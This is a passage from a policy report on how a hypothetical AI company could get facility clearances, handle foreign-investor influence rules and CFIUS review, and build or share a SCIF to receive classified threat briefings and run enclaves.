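The foreign owner may not see classified information under any of these arrangements. Proxy holders and trustees may talk to the owner about the business, within the terms of their agreement, but they make the decisions. The owner's veto can cover only major matters such as selling a substantial part of the company's assets, pledging them as security, merging, dissolving the company or filing for bankruptcy.

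Each successive remedy restricts the foreign owner more, but not the company. A company under a proxy agreement can compete for any classified work. A company under a special security agreement, which leaves its foreign owner more power, must meet an extra requirement for access to what the rules call "proscribed information": Top Secret material, sensitive compartmented information, special access programmes, secrets about nuclear weapons and materials, and the equipment and codes that protect government communications.

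To see any of this, the company needs a national interest determination, a finding that its access would be consistent with US national security. DCSA makes the finding, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must also agree for compartmented intelligence, the Energy Department for nuclear secrets and NSA for communications security. Jones puts the minimum wait at 60 days when another agency is involved, 30 for each stage. The company doesn't need fresh agreement each time it renews the same contract.

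Congress removed this step for certain companies that have special security agreements and owners in the "National Technology and Industrial Base", as the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) notes. That group includes Britain, Canada and Australia. Every company in the chain of ownership has to be in the group, so a British parent that owned Larkfield through a Luxembourg holding company wouldn't qualify.

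All the remedies except the board resolution also change how the company is run. The new outside directors, proxy holders or trustees must be US citizens living in the United States, with clearances as high as the company's and no earlier involvement with the company or its foreign owner. They and any cleared directors who are also company officers form a permanent government security committee, which oversees the protection of classified information. The facility security officer advises this committee, and management can't appoint or replace that officer without the committee chair's consent. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year and receives an annual report.

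DCSA can also require written plans, which it must approve before the remedy is final. One plan controls what non-US citizens can see, which matters to a company with many foreign researchers. Another separates the company's email and networks from the owner's. Others cover services the two businesses provide to each other and how close together their offices are, since a cleared company generally can't share an address with a foreign parent or its affiliates.

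### Three investments in Larkfield

Suppose a Gulf state's investment fund buys 8% of Larkfield's ordinary shares and gets no right to a board seat. Larkfield answers "yes" to the ownership question, and DCSA takes into account that the buyer is a government. The fund can't elect a director, so a board resolution may be enough. The resolution names the fund, describes its shares and certifies that the fund doesn't need classified information, won't get any and won't hold a position that could influence classified work. The board confirms every year that the arrangement still works. Larkfield's six readers can then see whatever their clearances and jobs allow.

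This would change if the fund had negotiated extra rights in a side letter. A veto over the choice of chief executive, for example, would give it much more power than its 8% stake alone. Larkfield would have to declare the veto, and DCSA might require its removal or a stronger remedy.

Two years later the fund raises its stake to 25% and takes one of Larkfield's nine board seats. American founders still control the company, so DCSA could accept a security control agreement. Larkfield adds a cleared outside director who has never dealt with the company or the fund. Its government security committee consists of that director and the chief executive, a cleared board member. The fund's representative can still vote on product launches, hiring plans and the annual budget, but takes no part in the committee's work. The six readers keep their full access, including to compartmented intelligence.

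A 25% stake won't always lead to this remedy, because the rules don't say what percentage amounts to effective control. If the other 75% belonged to thousands of small shareholders who rarely voted, the fund might in practice choose most of the board. DCSA could then treat the fund as the controlling owner.

The fund later buys out two founders, raising its stake to 60%. A security control agreement is then no longer enough, so if the fund wants to keep a say in the business, Larkfield needs a special security agreement, and the fund must accept a minority of board seats despite its majority stake. The readers could still see Secret reports. But if NSA's warning about the network switches were compartmented, they could read it only after a national interest determination, with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence's office. Gulf ownership does not exempt a company from that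 determination.

A proxy agreement would restore full access. The fund would keep its shares and profits, but proxy holders would vote those shares. A voting trust would also require the fund to give up legal title to the shares, and would give Larkfield no more access than a proxy agreement.

Both of these require Larkfield to be able to survive as a business without the fund's support, which a young AI company may struggle to do. If Larkfield loses money and relies on the fund to pay for its next training run, the fund can influence it by refusing to pay. Larkfield might need other investors before DCSA would accept a proxy agreement, however the fund's votes were arranged.

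If Larkfield and the fund rejected every remedy, an agency could still ask for a limited clearance in exceptional circumstances. This normally requires the owner's country to have an industrial security agreement with the United States. With a government as the controlling owner, a limited clearance couldn't cover any proscribed information, so Larkfield would be limited to reports classified Secret or below.

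DCSA does not publish how long this takes from start to finish. Jones found that the common estimates of six to eighteen months come from companies selling services and have no official source.

### Lenders, landlords and customers

Frontier companies commit large sums to computing, and some of the landlords and lenders they owe may be foreign. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing disclosed $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases. Commitments of that size can give a landlord or lender more influence than many shareholders have.

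The form covers this through its questions on debts and agreements. Larkfield must declare an obligation to a US company if a foreign person controls that company. So if the Gulf fund controls the American firm that owns Larkfield's data centre, Larkfield must declare the lease, even if the fund owns no shares in Larkfield. Larkfield must also say what it has pledged as security, whether the debt can be converted into shares, and whether the lender could take over its operations after a default.

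An AI company should take particular care over what it pledges as security for a loan. If Larkfield pledges all its assets and then defaults, the lender could claim the model weights. The FOCI rules would protect any classified reports in the safe, but they wouldn't stop a lender from claiming weights that belonged to Larkfield. The simplest solution is to exclude the weights and training code from the pledge when negotiating the loan.

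Foreign revenue is usually less dangerous. A million customers in forty countries can't easily act together, even if they supply half of Larkfield's income. DCSA should worry more about a single foreign ministry that supplies 12%, because it could threaten to cancel unless Larkfield gave the ministry's engineers closer access.

DCSA uses measures other than the five ownership remedies for these kinds of influence. It can ask the company to change or end a loan or contract, find other sources of income, show that it could manage without the foreign partner, or separate the part of the business that does classified work. Larkfield might refinance its Gulf loan with an American bank, for example. It would have more trouble replacing a data centre, because the chips, power supply and buildings take years to arrange.

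A partner that runs Larkfield's model in a data centre abroad poses a different risk, because it may have a copy of the weights on its own machines. Larkfield has to disclose the agreement, including any technology it shares and whether it has followed export controls. But DCSA mainly asks whether the partner could reach US classified information, and it could be satisfied on that point even if the weights were easy to steal.

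### Foreign stakes in leading AI companies

Anthropic has several state-owned foreign investors. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, announced in February 2026 that it had led a $30 billion funding round with the American firm Coatue (GIC, 2026). In May it co-led a $65 billion round, in which Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's Temasek were also significant investors (GIC, 2026). The Qatar Investment Authority took part in both rounds and in an earlier one in September 2025, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

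These announcements give the size of each round but not each fund's stake, though the valuations allow a rough estimate. Investors in the February round, which valued Anthropic at $380 billion, together bought about 8% of the company, and those in the May round, which valued it at $965 billion, bought about 7%. A fund would have needed well over half of either round to reach 5% in one purchase, and both rounds had many participants, so most of these funds probably hold less than 5% each. However, GIC and Temasek both belong to the Singaporean state, so their combined stake is the one to compare with the form's threshold.

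Anthropic's voting rules would make it hard for any of these investors to take control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. After the listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Another class of shares, held mainly by business partners, has almost no voting rights.

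With this structure, a foreign fund that bought ordinary shares on the stock market couldn't choose the board. If the fund passed 5%, a board resolution would probably be the natural remedy, unless the fund also had rights under a separate contract. DCSA would have reason to look just as closely at the trustees and co-founders, because they have the power to appoint directors. The form covers anyone with that power, whether or not they own a share of the profits.

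SpaceX owns the AI company xAI. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its stock market listing, warns investors that some of its government contracts require facility clearances and that it could lose classified work without them. This shows that the group has cleared facilities, but not that xAI has one.

Some of SpaceX's earlier foreign investors stayed hidden for years. *Before SpaceX IPO, investors in China secretly acquired stakes* (Elliott and Kaplan, 2026) reports that a businessman with ties to Chinese military contractors acquired a stake while SpaceX was still private, which the news organisation ProPublica had to go to court to find out. A version of the report in National Memo, *Chinese Investor With Military Links Secretly Acquired SpaceX IPO Stake* (2026), adds that an entity linked to Qatar's royal family also bought a stake. US senators Warren and Kim had already written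 to the defense secretary about earlier reports that middlemen were selling SpaceX shares to Chinese buyers. Their *Letter to the Department of Defense on Chinese Investment in SpaceX* (2026) called such ties a possible threat to national security.

These investors had little prospect of controlling SpaceX. One class of its shares carries ten votes each and elects 51% of the directors, according to *Letter to SpaceX* (2026), in which the investor association CII objects to the arrangement. The greater worry is disclosure, because a small investor who buys through a middleman may fall below the 5% threshold and never appear on the form. Such an investor has no power over the board but may still try to get technical information from the company or use the connection to meet its staff.

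OpenAI also has foreign investors, including the Japanese group SoftBank. Japan is a close ally, which should count in SoftBank's favour when DCSA considers where the foreign influence comes from. But Japan isn't one of the countries named above whose owners can skip a national interest determination.

Outsiders can rarely tell which remedy a company uses. Jones notes that no federal source publishes even the total number of cleared facilities with FOCI safeguards. A company's silence about safeguards is therefore poor evidence that it has none or doesn't need them.

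### Review by the foreign-investment committee

Larkfield's investors may also have to deal with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that the Treasury chairs. CFIUS reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business, along with some smaller investments and property purchases. When the business also needs classified access, CFIUS and DCSA work at the same time but under separate rules and deadlines.

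CFIUS considers what a transaction could do to national security, while DCSA considers whether a company can keep classified information away from foreign interests. CFIUS might approve the Gulf fund's 25% stake in Larkfield, and DCSA could still refuse to clear the company because the company won't appoint an outside director. The deal would go ahead, but the six readers would get no briefings.

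Conversely, DCSA might accept the fund's offer to put its 60% into a proxy agreement, but CFIUS could still object because the fund's commercial contracts with Larkfield would give it early access to new models. Larkfield could also have a FOCI problem with nothing for CFIUS to review, such as growing too dependent on one foreign customer.

Approval from DCSA is therefore no reason to expect approval from CFIUS, or the reverse. But if DCSA and the company can't agree on the main terms of a FOCI plan, DCSA may recommend that CFIUS investigate the whole transaction. Larkfield should show both bodies the same shareholder agreement, including every side letter, before it counts on the money.

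### Foreign investors and the reading room

The FOCI remedies suit a reading room well because they are designed to keep foreign owners away from government secrets, and a foreign investor has no legitimate business reason to see a classified report about network switches. Under a board resolution or a security control agreement, Larkfield can give the six readers everything they need without restricting the investor much.

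Information could still get out through the company's decisions. Suppose the briefing leads Larkfield to replace all four hundred switches at a cost of $12 million. The fund's director sees the request in the budget and asks why working equipment has to be replaced. The chief executive can't answer, and a careful director might guess the threat and roughly when the government learned of it. Larkfield could reduce this risk by giving its security chief a general equipment budget, which the board approves once a year without a list of purchases.

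Which briefings a company receives may also depend on the investor's country. An agency would hesitate to describe the Gulf state's hacking operations to a company whose largest shareholder is that state. Even if the remedies were legally sufficient, the agency could withhold the report, and Larkfield would then learn less about the one government that has a representative on its board.

DHS's programme for critical infrastructure makes this limit explicit. It can admit a company under FOCI only if the government has authorised the information for release to the investor's country. The briefing can't include nuclear secrets. The other agencies that clear companies must also agree to the safeguards, and if they don't, the dispute may go to the president's national security adviser. Under this programme, if a Gulf state controlled Larkfield, the company could receive only information that the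 United States was willing to share with that state.

The heavier remedies may not be worthwhile for a company that wants only a few briefings a year. A special security agreement requires new directors, a permanent committee, several written plans and yearly reports, even if only six people will use the reading room. The company can receive an unclassified tear line without any of these measures.

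### Foreign investors and the enclave

The remedies work much less well for an enclave, because the secret inside belongs to the company and the investor owns part of the company. If the weights are unclassified, DCSA has no reason to assess FOCI for the enclave. Larkfield could have a perfect security control agreement for its reading room while the fund's director asked for and received a detailed presentation on its newest training methods.

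The director may even have a good claim to the information, because directors need to know about a company's main assets to do their job, and shareholder agreements often give large investors further rights to information. This insider has an official role, and one good explanation in a board meeting may be enough to reveal an algorithmic secret.

If the government classified the enclave's contents, the remedies would cover them. The fund would then own 25% of a product that its representative couldn't examine. Investors in defence companies accept something similar, so this could work, but it would affect the price. A defence company can often isolate one classified programme and tell its foreign owners about everything else. But nearly all of Larkfield's business depends on its best model, so putting that model off limits would leave the fund's director with little to oversee.

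A Pentagon rule proposed on 7 May 2026 would extend FOCI checks to defence contracts that involve no classified information, according to the law firm Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026). DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026) says the rule would cover contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million and bring in tens of thousands of companies. It generally excludes commercial products and services, although officials could extend it to some of them. A standard subscription to Larkfield's model would probably be exempt, but a version built for the Pentagon might not be. The rule would not apply to a company with no defence contract, even if its weights were valuable.

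For an unclassified enclave, Larkfield would have to write its own version of the remedies into its investor agreements. It could copy most of the measures: a security committee without foreign representatives, separate networks, a ban on investors' staff entering the site, and a clause barring shareholders and the directors they appoint from receiving weights, training code or unpublished methods. An outside auditor could check compliance each year in place of DCSA.

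These terms would be weaker than a government agreement. DCSA can suspend a company's clearance if it breaks its promises, whereas Larkfield would have to sue its own investor or persuade its board to act against one of its members. Larkfield should settle the terms before it takes the investor's money, because a shareholder who already has a right to information will expect something in return for giving it up.

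## Building and running a reading room

Suppose Larkfield has its facility clearance and DCSA has accepted its safeguards against foreign influence. It still needs a room where its six readers can read classified reports. According to ISOO's minutes, cleared companies that follow DCSA's procedures have been able since January 2026 to approve their own "open storage" areas, where ordinary classified reports can stay out on desks overnight. But the most useful warnings are probably compartmented, and for those Larkfield needs a SCIF, which only the government can approve.

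Most of the rules for a small SCIF come from two documents. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) sets the general standards. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) adds detailed measurements, including the spacing of wall studs.

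### Sponsor, site and security plan

Planning starts with an accrediting official, the government officer who will decide whether the room may be used for compartmented intelligence. This official has to approve the concept, security plan and final design before construction starts, so Larkfield shouldn't hire an architect until it has an accrediting official. The official also needs to know early whether people will talk in the room or only read, whether papers will stay overnight, and whether the room will have a classified computer.

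Some manufacturers sell prefabricated rooms that they advertise as built to SCIF standards. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that these claims may be inaccurate, and the accrediting official still has to approve the finished room.

Most of Larkfield's readers work in San Francisco, so putting the reading room there saves the most travel, and the data-centre manager can use a government office in Texas. An interior room on an upper floor is easiest to protect. Windows must stay shut and block both sight and sound, and any window less than 18 feet above the ground also needs an alarm and protection against forced entry. The official will want to know who occupies the rest of the building and the buildings next door, and may ask for more protection if a hostile country has a diplomatic post nearby. Larkfield should expect this to come up because China has a consulate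 in San Francisco.

If an office building has its own badge readers and lift controls, the official may count these as "security in depth", meaning layers that raise the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach the SCIF. Larkfield could then be allowed a slower alarm response and, in some cases, lighter walls.

If Larkfield rents the office, it may need the landlord's consent for the work. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) advises tenants to check what the lease lets them alter, how long it has left, and who maintains the room. It also suggests negotiating a right to leave if the building can't take the required upgrades. A lease with two years left is a poor choice, because the room may take that long to open.

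Before Larkfield signs a building contract, it needs a construction security plan. A site security manager, who is solely responsible for security on the project, writes the plan, and the official approves it. On a small job, the official may let an existing employee serve as the manager alongside other work. The plan covers who may enter the site, how guards check them, and how the company protects the drawings, which nobody may send or post online without encryption. US companies must do the building work, normally with workers who are US citizens or permanent residents. The manager inspects the site during the work and must tell the official about any breach of the plan within three business days.

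### Walls, doors and alarms

The standard wall has three layers of plasterboard, one outside and two inside, on studs 16 inches apart with sound-absorbing material between them. It must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, past any suspended tiles, with sealant along the top and bottom. If papers stay out overnight and the building has no security in depth, the wall also needs steel mesh or plywood to slow a burglar.

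People outside the room may hear loud speech faintly but must not be able to understand it. A room for video conferences needs more soundproofing, enough that a radio at full volume is faint or inaudible from outside. Testers play loud speech through a speaker six feet from each wall and check what gets through. If sound leaks through a door or vent, Larkfield can add a noise generator there. These measures prevent accidental overhearing but, according to the specifications, aren't designed to defeat someone with listening equipment.

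The room has one main door, which closes by itself and has a government-approved combination lock. Air ducts usually need bars or a grille if the opening is larger than 96 square inches, slightly more than a sheet of letter paper.

Electronic equipment leaks faint signals that an eavesdropper can pick up from a distance. Protection against this is called TEMPEST, and a certified specialist reviews the plans to decide whether the room needs any. A room with paper reports and no classified computer may not need radio shielding.

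Larkfield should decide on shielding early, because it costs much more to add later and the rules are changing. Sources disagree about the current rules. Stolley and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a new version of ICD 705 already required shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild. But the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, written after a government memo of May 2026, says the 2021 specifications still apply and a revision is coming. The later account is more convincing, since ISOO's minutes show that companies were still waiting for a revised standard in March 2026.

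The deadline for older rooms has also become less certain. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs in the country to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). The May 2026 memo dropped the compliance plans that companies had been making for that date, though Cushman & Wakefield expects the new requirements to apply to existing rooms eventually. Larkfield would be wise to build to the 2021 specifications and ask its official whether to install shielding anyway.

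An alarm system with motion sensors and door switches must protect the room whenever it is empty. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the papers are in an approved safe. If the papers are left out, the limit is five minutes, or 15 in a building with security in depth.

A person with access to compartmented intelligence must also come in after each alarm, normally within an hour, to inspect the room and reset the system. This is a burden for a company with six readers. The data-centre manager lives too far away and the executive will probably want to be excused, so the other four would each be on call one week in four. If the alarm system breaks down, a reader has to stay in the room until it is repaired, unless guards watch the outside continuously.

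### Phones, computers and secure lines

Readers leave their phones, smartwatches and laptops in lockers outside. The official can make exceptions for some work devices after a risk assessment. Medical devices need a technical review, so a reader with a wireless hearing aid or insulin pump should report it well before the first briefing.

The simplest room has no electronic link to the government, and a briefer brings the papers. With a secure video link, an analyst in Washington could brief Larkfield the same afternoon, but the room would need the higher standard of soundproofing. A classified terminal would let readers look for reports themselves, but the government has to authorise the computer system separately from the room. In early 2026, DCSA was taking an average of 64 days to authorise companies' classified systems, according to ISOO. Authorisation for an intelligence agency's own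 network could take longer.

Even an ordinary office phone has to be a type that can't pick up conversation while it's on the hook, and speakerphones need special permission. Larkfield might find it easier not to have a phone.

### Accreditation and upkeep

When the room is ready, the official or a delegate inspects it and reviews its paperwork, including the security plan, the TEMPEST review, the alarm test results, the operating procedures and an emergency plan. Cushman & Wakefield estimates that the whole job, from planning to accreditation, takes 12 to 24 months or longer. Stolley and colleagues treat a wait of 12 to 18 months for accreditation as typical, so two years would be the safer assumption for the whole job.

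Larkfield should avoid needing a waiver, which is permission not to meet one of the standards. Every US intelligence agency has to accept a SCIF that another agency has accredited without waivers. If NSA accredited Larkfield's room with a waiver, the FBI could refuse to use it.

Once the room is open, the company tests the alarms twice a year. Every year it also inspects the room, reviews its procedures and holds an emergency drill. It keeps visitor logs for two years and generally changes the lock combination when someone who knows it no longer needs access. The government inspects the room at least every five years. Under a rule introduced in 2022, an accreditation may also have an expiry date, according to Adamo Security's *What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*. After that date, Larkfield would need a new letter of accreditation to keep using the room.

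### A room that stores nothing overnight

Larkfield could avoid storage by having the briefer take every paper away. The government calls this kind of room a secure working area. It needs the same standard wall, soundproofing, combination lock and alarms as a small SCIF that keeps its papers in a safe, with the same 15-minute response. Larkfield would save little more than the safe, and could not reread a report the next morning.

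A temporary secure working area is much easier to set up. It needs no special construction, and the official decides whether it needs an alarm, but it must meet the sound standard if people will talk in it. The company can use it for compartmented material for only less than 40 hours a month, and the accreditation lasts at most a year. To extend the accreditation, the company needs a plan to turn the room into a permanent SCIF or secure working area. Between briefings, the room stays locked and only people with at least a Secret clearance may enter, so it can't also be used as an ordinary meeting room.

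A weekly two-hour briefing would take less than ten hours a month. A temporary room is therefore the best way for Larkfield to begin, if an official will agree to one. Larkfield should still ask DCSA whether its facility clearance must cover storage if the briefer takes all papers away.

### Four ways to hear the same briefing

| Option | What has to happen first | Who controls access | In an emergency | Suits a company that |
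|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own room | Design, building and accreditation, perhaps two years | The company, under the official's rules | Readers can meet at once, if a briefer or secure link is available | Gets briefings most weeks |
| A shared commercial SCIF | An agreement with the operator and the agency | The operator | The room may be in use | Needs a room about once a month |
| Visits to a government site | An agency's invitation and a check of each visitor's clearance | The agency | Readers travel to the agency's office | Gets a few briefings a year |
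| A standing joint centre | Someone has to create one | The government and companies together | Permanent staff could call the company in | Wants to pool information with other companies |

Shared rooms are becoming easier to find. The Department of War (the Pentagon) has announced a Secure Space Network for companies without access to accredited rooms. It plans about 50 mobile SCIFs, according to DefenseScoop, and MeriTalk reports that it also wants fixed sites for longer-term use. It will put the mobile rooms at places such as military bases and APEX Accelerators, which help businesses sell to the government. The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, was also looking for firms to run accredited SCIFs for companies, according to G2Xchange's *SCIF Space OT* (2026).

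Companies would still need a facility clearance under either programme, as Holland & Knight (2026) point out about the Pentagon's network. Both programmes are for companies that do classified work. Larkfield only wants to listen, so it may have to wait behind firms with contracts to finish.

Under a companion standard from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, when agencies share a SCIF, the tenant accepts the existing accreditation and normally pays for any changes it needs. Larkfield should therefore check that a shared room's accreditation covers conversation, because briefings can't be held in a room approved only for silent reading. According to ISOO, DCSA has also introduced a system for shared sites that keeps no data there, so one company wouldn't leave files behind for the next.

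Visiting a government site avoids nearly all of this work, but the host still has to confirm each visitor's clearance. Without that confirmation, a visitor may enter under escort but can't hear anything classified. Larkfield's security officer should send the readers' details well ahead and check that the host has received them.

### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

Rebecca Hersman, a GovAI researcher who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has made the most developed proposal for a joint centre. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) calls for an AI Threat Fusion Center where government and frontier companies would exchange classified information every day. The article followed a dispute in June, when the government made Anthropic withdraw two models for more than two weeks over their hacking abilities. Hersman argues that the two sides had no shared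 facts or agreed procedures and had to improvise.

The centre would have a small core of people with clearances. Others would be read in once, when a particular problem required their knowledge, and the most sensitive subjects would remain in separate compartments. Hersman thinks it would be unrealistic, and wrong, to spread such information widely through companies that employ many foreign citizens. The centre would therefore rely on tear lines and lowering the classification of reports after a set time. It would also have secure rooms and classified computers for testing companies' models.

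Companies would supply information too, such as suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and signs that foreign spies were targeting them. They wouldn't share proprietary information or logs that identify users. Companies might fear being punished for what they report, so Hersman wants a firm barrier between the centre and regulators or police, and legal protection for companies that share in good faith. Companies and government would jointly govern the centre.

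The centre would help Larkfield mainly with misuse of its model, rather than with the problem in its Texas data centre. Hersman wants the centre to concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, beginning with biology, because other bodies already share information about hacking. The centre's analysts could tell Larkfield how a hostile laboratory might misuse the model, but they might never receive a report about network switches.

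The proposal leaves open which agency would host the centre, and its legal protections may need action by Congress. Joint governance might make the intelligence agencies more cautious, since a report shared with one company could reach its competitors. Hersman suggests adding the centre to the partnerships that the president's June memorandum ordered. This could help it start sooner, but the memorandum doesn't call for such a centre.

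### From the briefing to the repair

In any of these rooms, the hardest part comes after the briefing. Suppose NSA tells Larkfield's readers more about the attacks on the make of network switch Larkfield uses. Technicians change each switch's settings through a web page. The intruders reach that page from an infected office laptop, use the flaw to create an account, and copy traffic from the data centre at night. NSA knows the name they give the account. This is the most useful detail in the report and also the most sensitive, because the intruders would change the name if they learned anyone was looking for it.

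The head of security now knows what is wrong but can't tell the network engineers in Texas, who have no clearances. The three intrusion hunters have heard everything, but they can't type the account name into Larkfield's search tools, because that would put classified information on an unclassified system.

Before leaving the room, the head of security should ask the briefer which changes Larkfield can make that day and how to describe them to staff, so that no one who has read the classified material has to guess what might reveal it.

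Some changes need no special explanation, because a careful company would make them anyway:

- Block the settings page from every computer except two that administrators use.
- Check every account on the network equipment against the staff list.
- Change all the administrators' passwords.
- Keep network logs for a year instead of a month.

Larkfield should make these changes to all of its network equipment, since an order about only one make of switch would hint at the secret. The account check might expose the intruders, because an engineer who compares every account with the staff list will find the one that belongs to nobody, without being told its name.

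Other steps are difficult to take without giving a reason. Larkfield can't warn another AI company, ask the manufacturer to fix the flaw, or tell its researchers why it wants to stop a training run for the weekend.

To pass the details to its engineers, Larkfield needs a tear line, which is a version of the intelligence that can be shared at a lower classification. The briefer probably can't write one on the spot, because the agency that produced the intelligence has to agree to release it. Larkfield will have a better chance if it asks for very little. The engineers need only the make of switch, the affected software versions and the setting to change.

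Changes that need no explanation are worth making at once, even when a tear line is on its way. Suppose the tear line, a couple of sentences long, arrives nine days after the briefing, and the engineers then update 40 of the 400 switches each night. They finish on day 19, having spent almost half of that time waiting for the tear line. If Larkfield blocked the settings page on the day after the briefing, it closed the intruders' usual route 18 days before the last update.

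This process can fail in several ways. The agency may refuse to issue a tear line because so few people know about the flaw that any mention would reveal its source. It may release something too vague to use, such as advice to install updates promptly, which the engineers will treat like dozens of similar notices. Even a good tear line can fail if the engineers have other urgent work and nobody can explain why this job should come first.

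Larkfield can prepare for that last problem by letting the head of security mark a job as urgent without giving a reason. It should use the same label for ordinary urgent work, or staff will be able to tell from the label that there has been a briefing. The intrusion hunters should also go back to the room and tell NSA what they found. Otherwise the agency won't learn whether its warning was useful, and may make the same mistakes in the next warning.

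### How useful other programmes have been

Experts want more sharing of this kind. Gekker and colleagues consulted leaders who ranked information and incident sharing second among AI security priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. But these rankings reflect what the leaders hope to get from sharing, and audits of existing programmes for companies in other industries are less encouraging.

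In November 2017, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an audit of how DHS shared cyber threat information with other agencies and companies. DHS had classified the information properly and kept track of the recipients' clearances, according to Security Magazine's *DHS Can Improve Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2017). But the inspector general also found that DHS needed to apply required settings and install security patches sooner on the systems that held this information.

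The information also included too little detail about particular incidents and intruders' methods, according to AFCEA, an association for people who work in defence communications and intelligence. Some companies and agencies turned to other programmes for better data. DHS also kept its classified and unclassified threat information in separate databases, which made it harder for analysts to get a complete view of threats. That separation would slow down anyone writing a tear line, because the writer has to check how much is already public.

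The inspector general also found problems with timeliness and warned that DHS couldn't increase participation without doing more to reach companies. DHS accepted all five of the audit's recommendations.

Later reviews suggest that sharing remained difficult. In 2024 the inspector general found that an automated programme for sending out threat data had serious problems, partly because of concerns about security at CISA, which runs it (The Washington Times, 2024). A further review, covering 2023 and 2024, found that CISA had no final plan for the programme once the law behind it expired (HSToday, *OIG*). The programme carries unclassified data, so its problems are only indirect evidence about reading rooms, but they matter to Larkfield because most of its staff can only use unclassified warnings.

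All this evidence is about how well the government delivered information. It doesn't show how often a classified briefing led a company to fix something, so Larkfield would have to keep its own record.

### Signs that the room is failing

Larkfield can detect the most likely failures by counting a few things every three months. The limits in this table are suggestions, and no government rule requires them.

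| Failure | What to count | Time to act when |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the room | Days with a briefing or a reading session | There are fewer than three in a quarter |
| The briefings are stale | Items that were already public on the day of the briefing | They make up more than half of the total |
| The readers lack authority | Changes the readers asked for that began within a week | Fewer than half of them did |
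| The government listens but doesn't share | Reports Larkfield gave, briefings it received, and tear lines it requested and got | Larkfield has given reports for two quarters and received nothing it could use |

Most of the figures are easy to collect because the alarm system already records who switches it off, and the visitor log shows when a briefer came. Larkfield should ask its accrediting official where to keep the totals, since even the number of briefings on one subject might be sensitive.

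An empty room may mean agencies have nothing to report, or that they have forgotten about Larkfield. The company should ask for a briefing before deciding whether to keep the room. If the next quarter is no better, it can give up the room and visit a government office when invited. That would free four people from being on call.

Stale briefings are harder to judge. A report that repeats last month's public warning is a poor use of a SCIF, unless it adds that the intruders are now interested in AI companies. Larkfield should count an item as new if any part of it would change what the company does. If most items fail that test, Larkfield can give the agency a list of the equipment it uses and the questions it most wants answered.

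The readers' lack of authority to act is Larkfield's own fault and the easiest problem to fix. If the executive among the six readers stops attending, the security team may receive excellent intelligence and still wait weeks for permission to shut down a few machines.

The last failure is the most awkward, because Larkfield may not want to offend an agency that it hopes will warn it. Agencies may also have good reasons for silence, such as protecting a source or an investigation. But Larkfield can reasonably ask for an answer to each report within, say, 30 days, even if only to say that the agency has nothing to add. It should get that promise in writing when it signs the partnership, and a limit on how the government may use what Larkfield tells it.

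## Choosing the kind of enclave and its legal basis

"Classified enclave" can mean three kinds of site: a government site that runs a copy of a commercial model, a company site built like a SCIF, or a site where the government has classified the model's development. Larkfield has to decide which one it wants before it hires an architect, because the three have different owners, entry rules and penalties for leaks.

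| | Government-run copy | Company enclave | Classified development site |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is inside | A commercial model working on government secrets | The company's own weights, training clusters or methods | A model whose development is a government secret |
| What is legally classified | The government's data, and probably any model trained on it | Nothing | The weights and the methods |
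| Who approves the site | A government official | The company's security chief | A government official |
| Whose secrets it protects | The government's | The company's | Both |
| Current state | Several in use | A draft standard | No publicly known example at a frontier company |

### Government sites that run a copy

The best-documented example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models there and share it with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025). The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network. By 28 August it was running OpenAI's o3 model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

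Nobody can download a model onto an air-gapped network, so an OpenAI representative reportedly carried the weights to Los Alamos that May in locked metal cases, with an armed escort. The government controls the computer and decides who uses it. There seems to be no public account of whether the weights can be removed, or of who would destroy them when a newer model replaced them.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced similar agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House. The president's June memorandum requires agencies to prevent companies, by contract or otherwise, from disabling, degrading or materially changing an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires agencies to start exchanging models across several enclaves by early October, so if Larkfield supplies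 a copy, it should ask for a list of every site that will hold one.

The three nuclear laboratories have also built a model, called Chandler, because commercial models often did badly on questions about their specialised work. Each laboratory trained the model on its own data, which stayed on site. After each round, software sent the updated weights between the laboratories, averaged them into a single model and started the next round from there. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes the prototype, which was working by December 2025. The government built this model for itself, and its weights regularly leave each site under a written agreement between the laboratories. The laboratories eventually aim to train on classified data, though the prototype may not have used any.

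The Pentagon wants to do something similar with commercial models, which so far have been used to answer questions about classified documents but not trained on them. Under a plan reported in 2026, companies such as OpenAI or xAI would train a copy of their model on classified data in an accredited data centre, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only rarely. Officials planned to begin with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. The reported plan doesn't settle who would own the trained weights.

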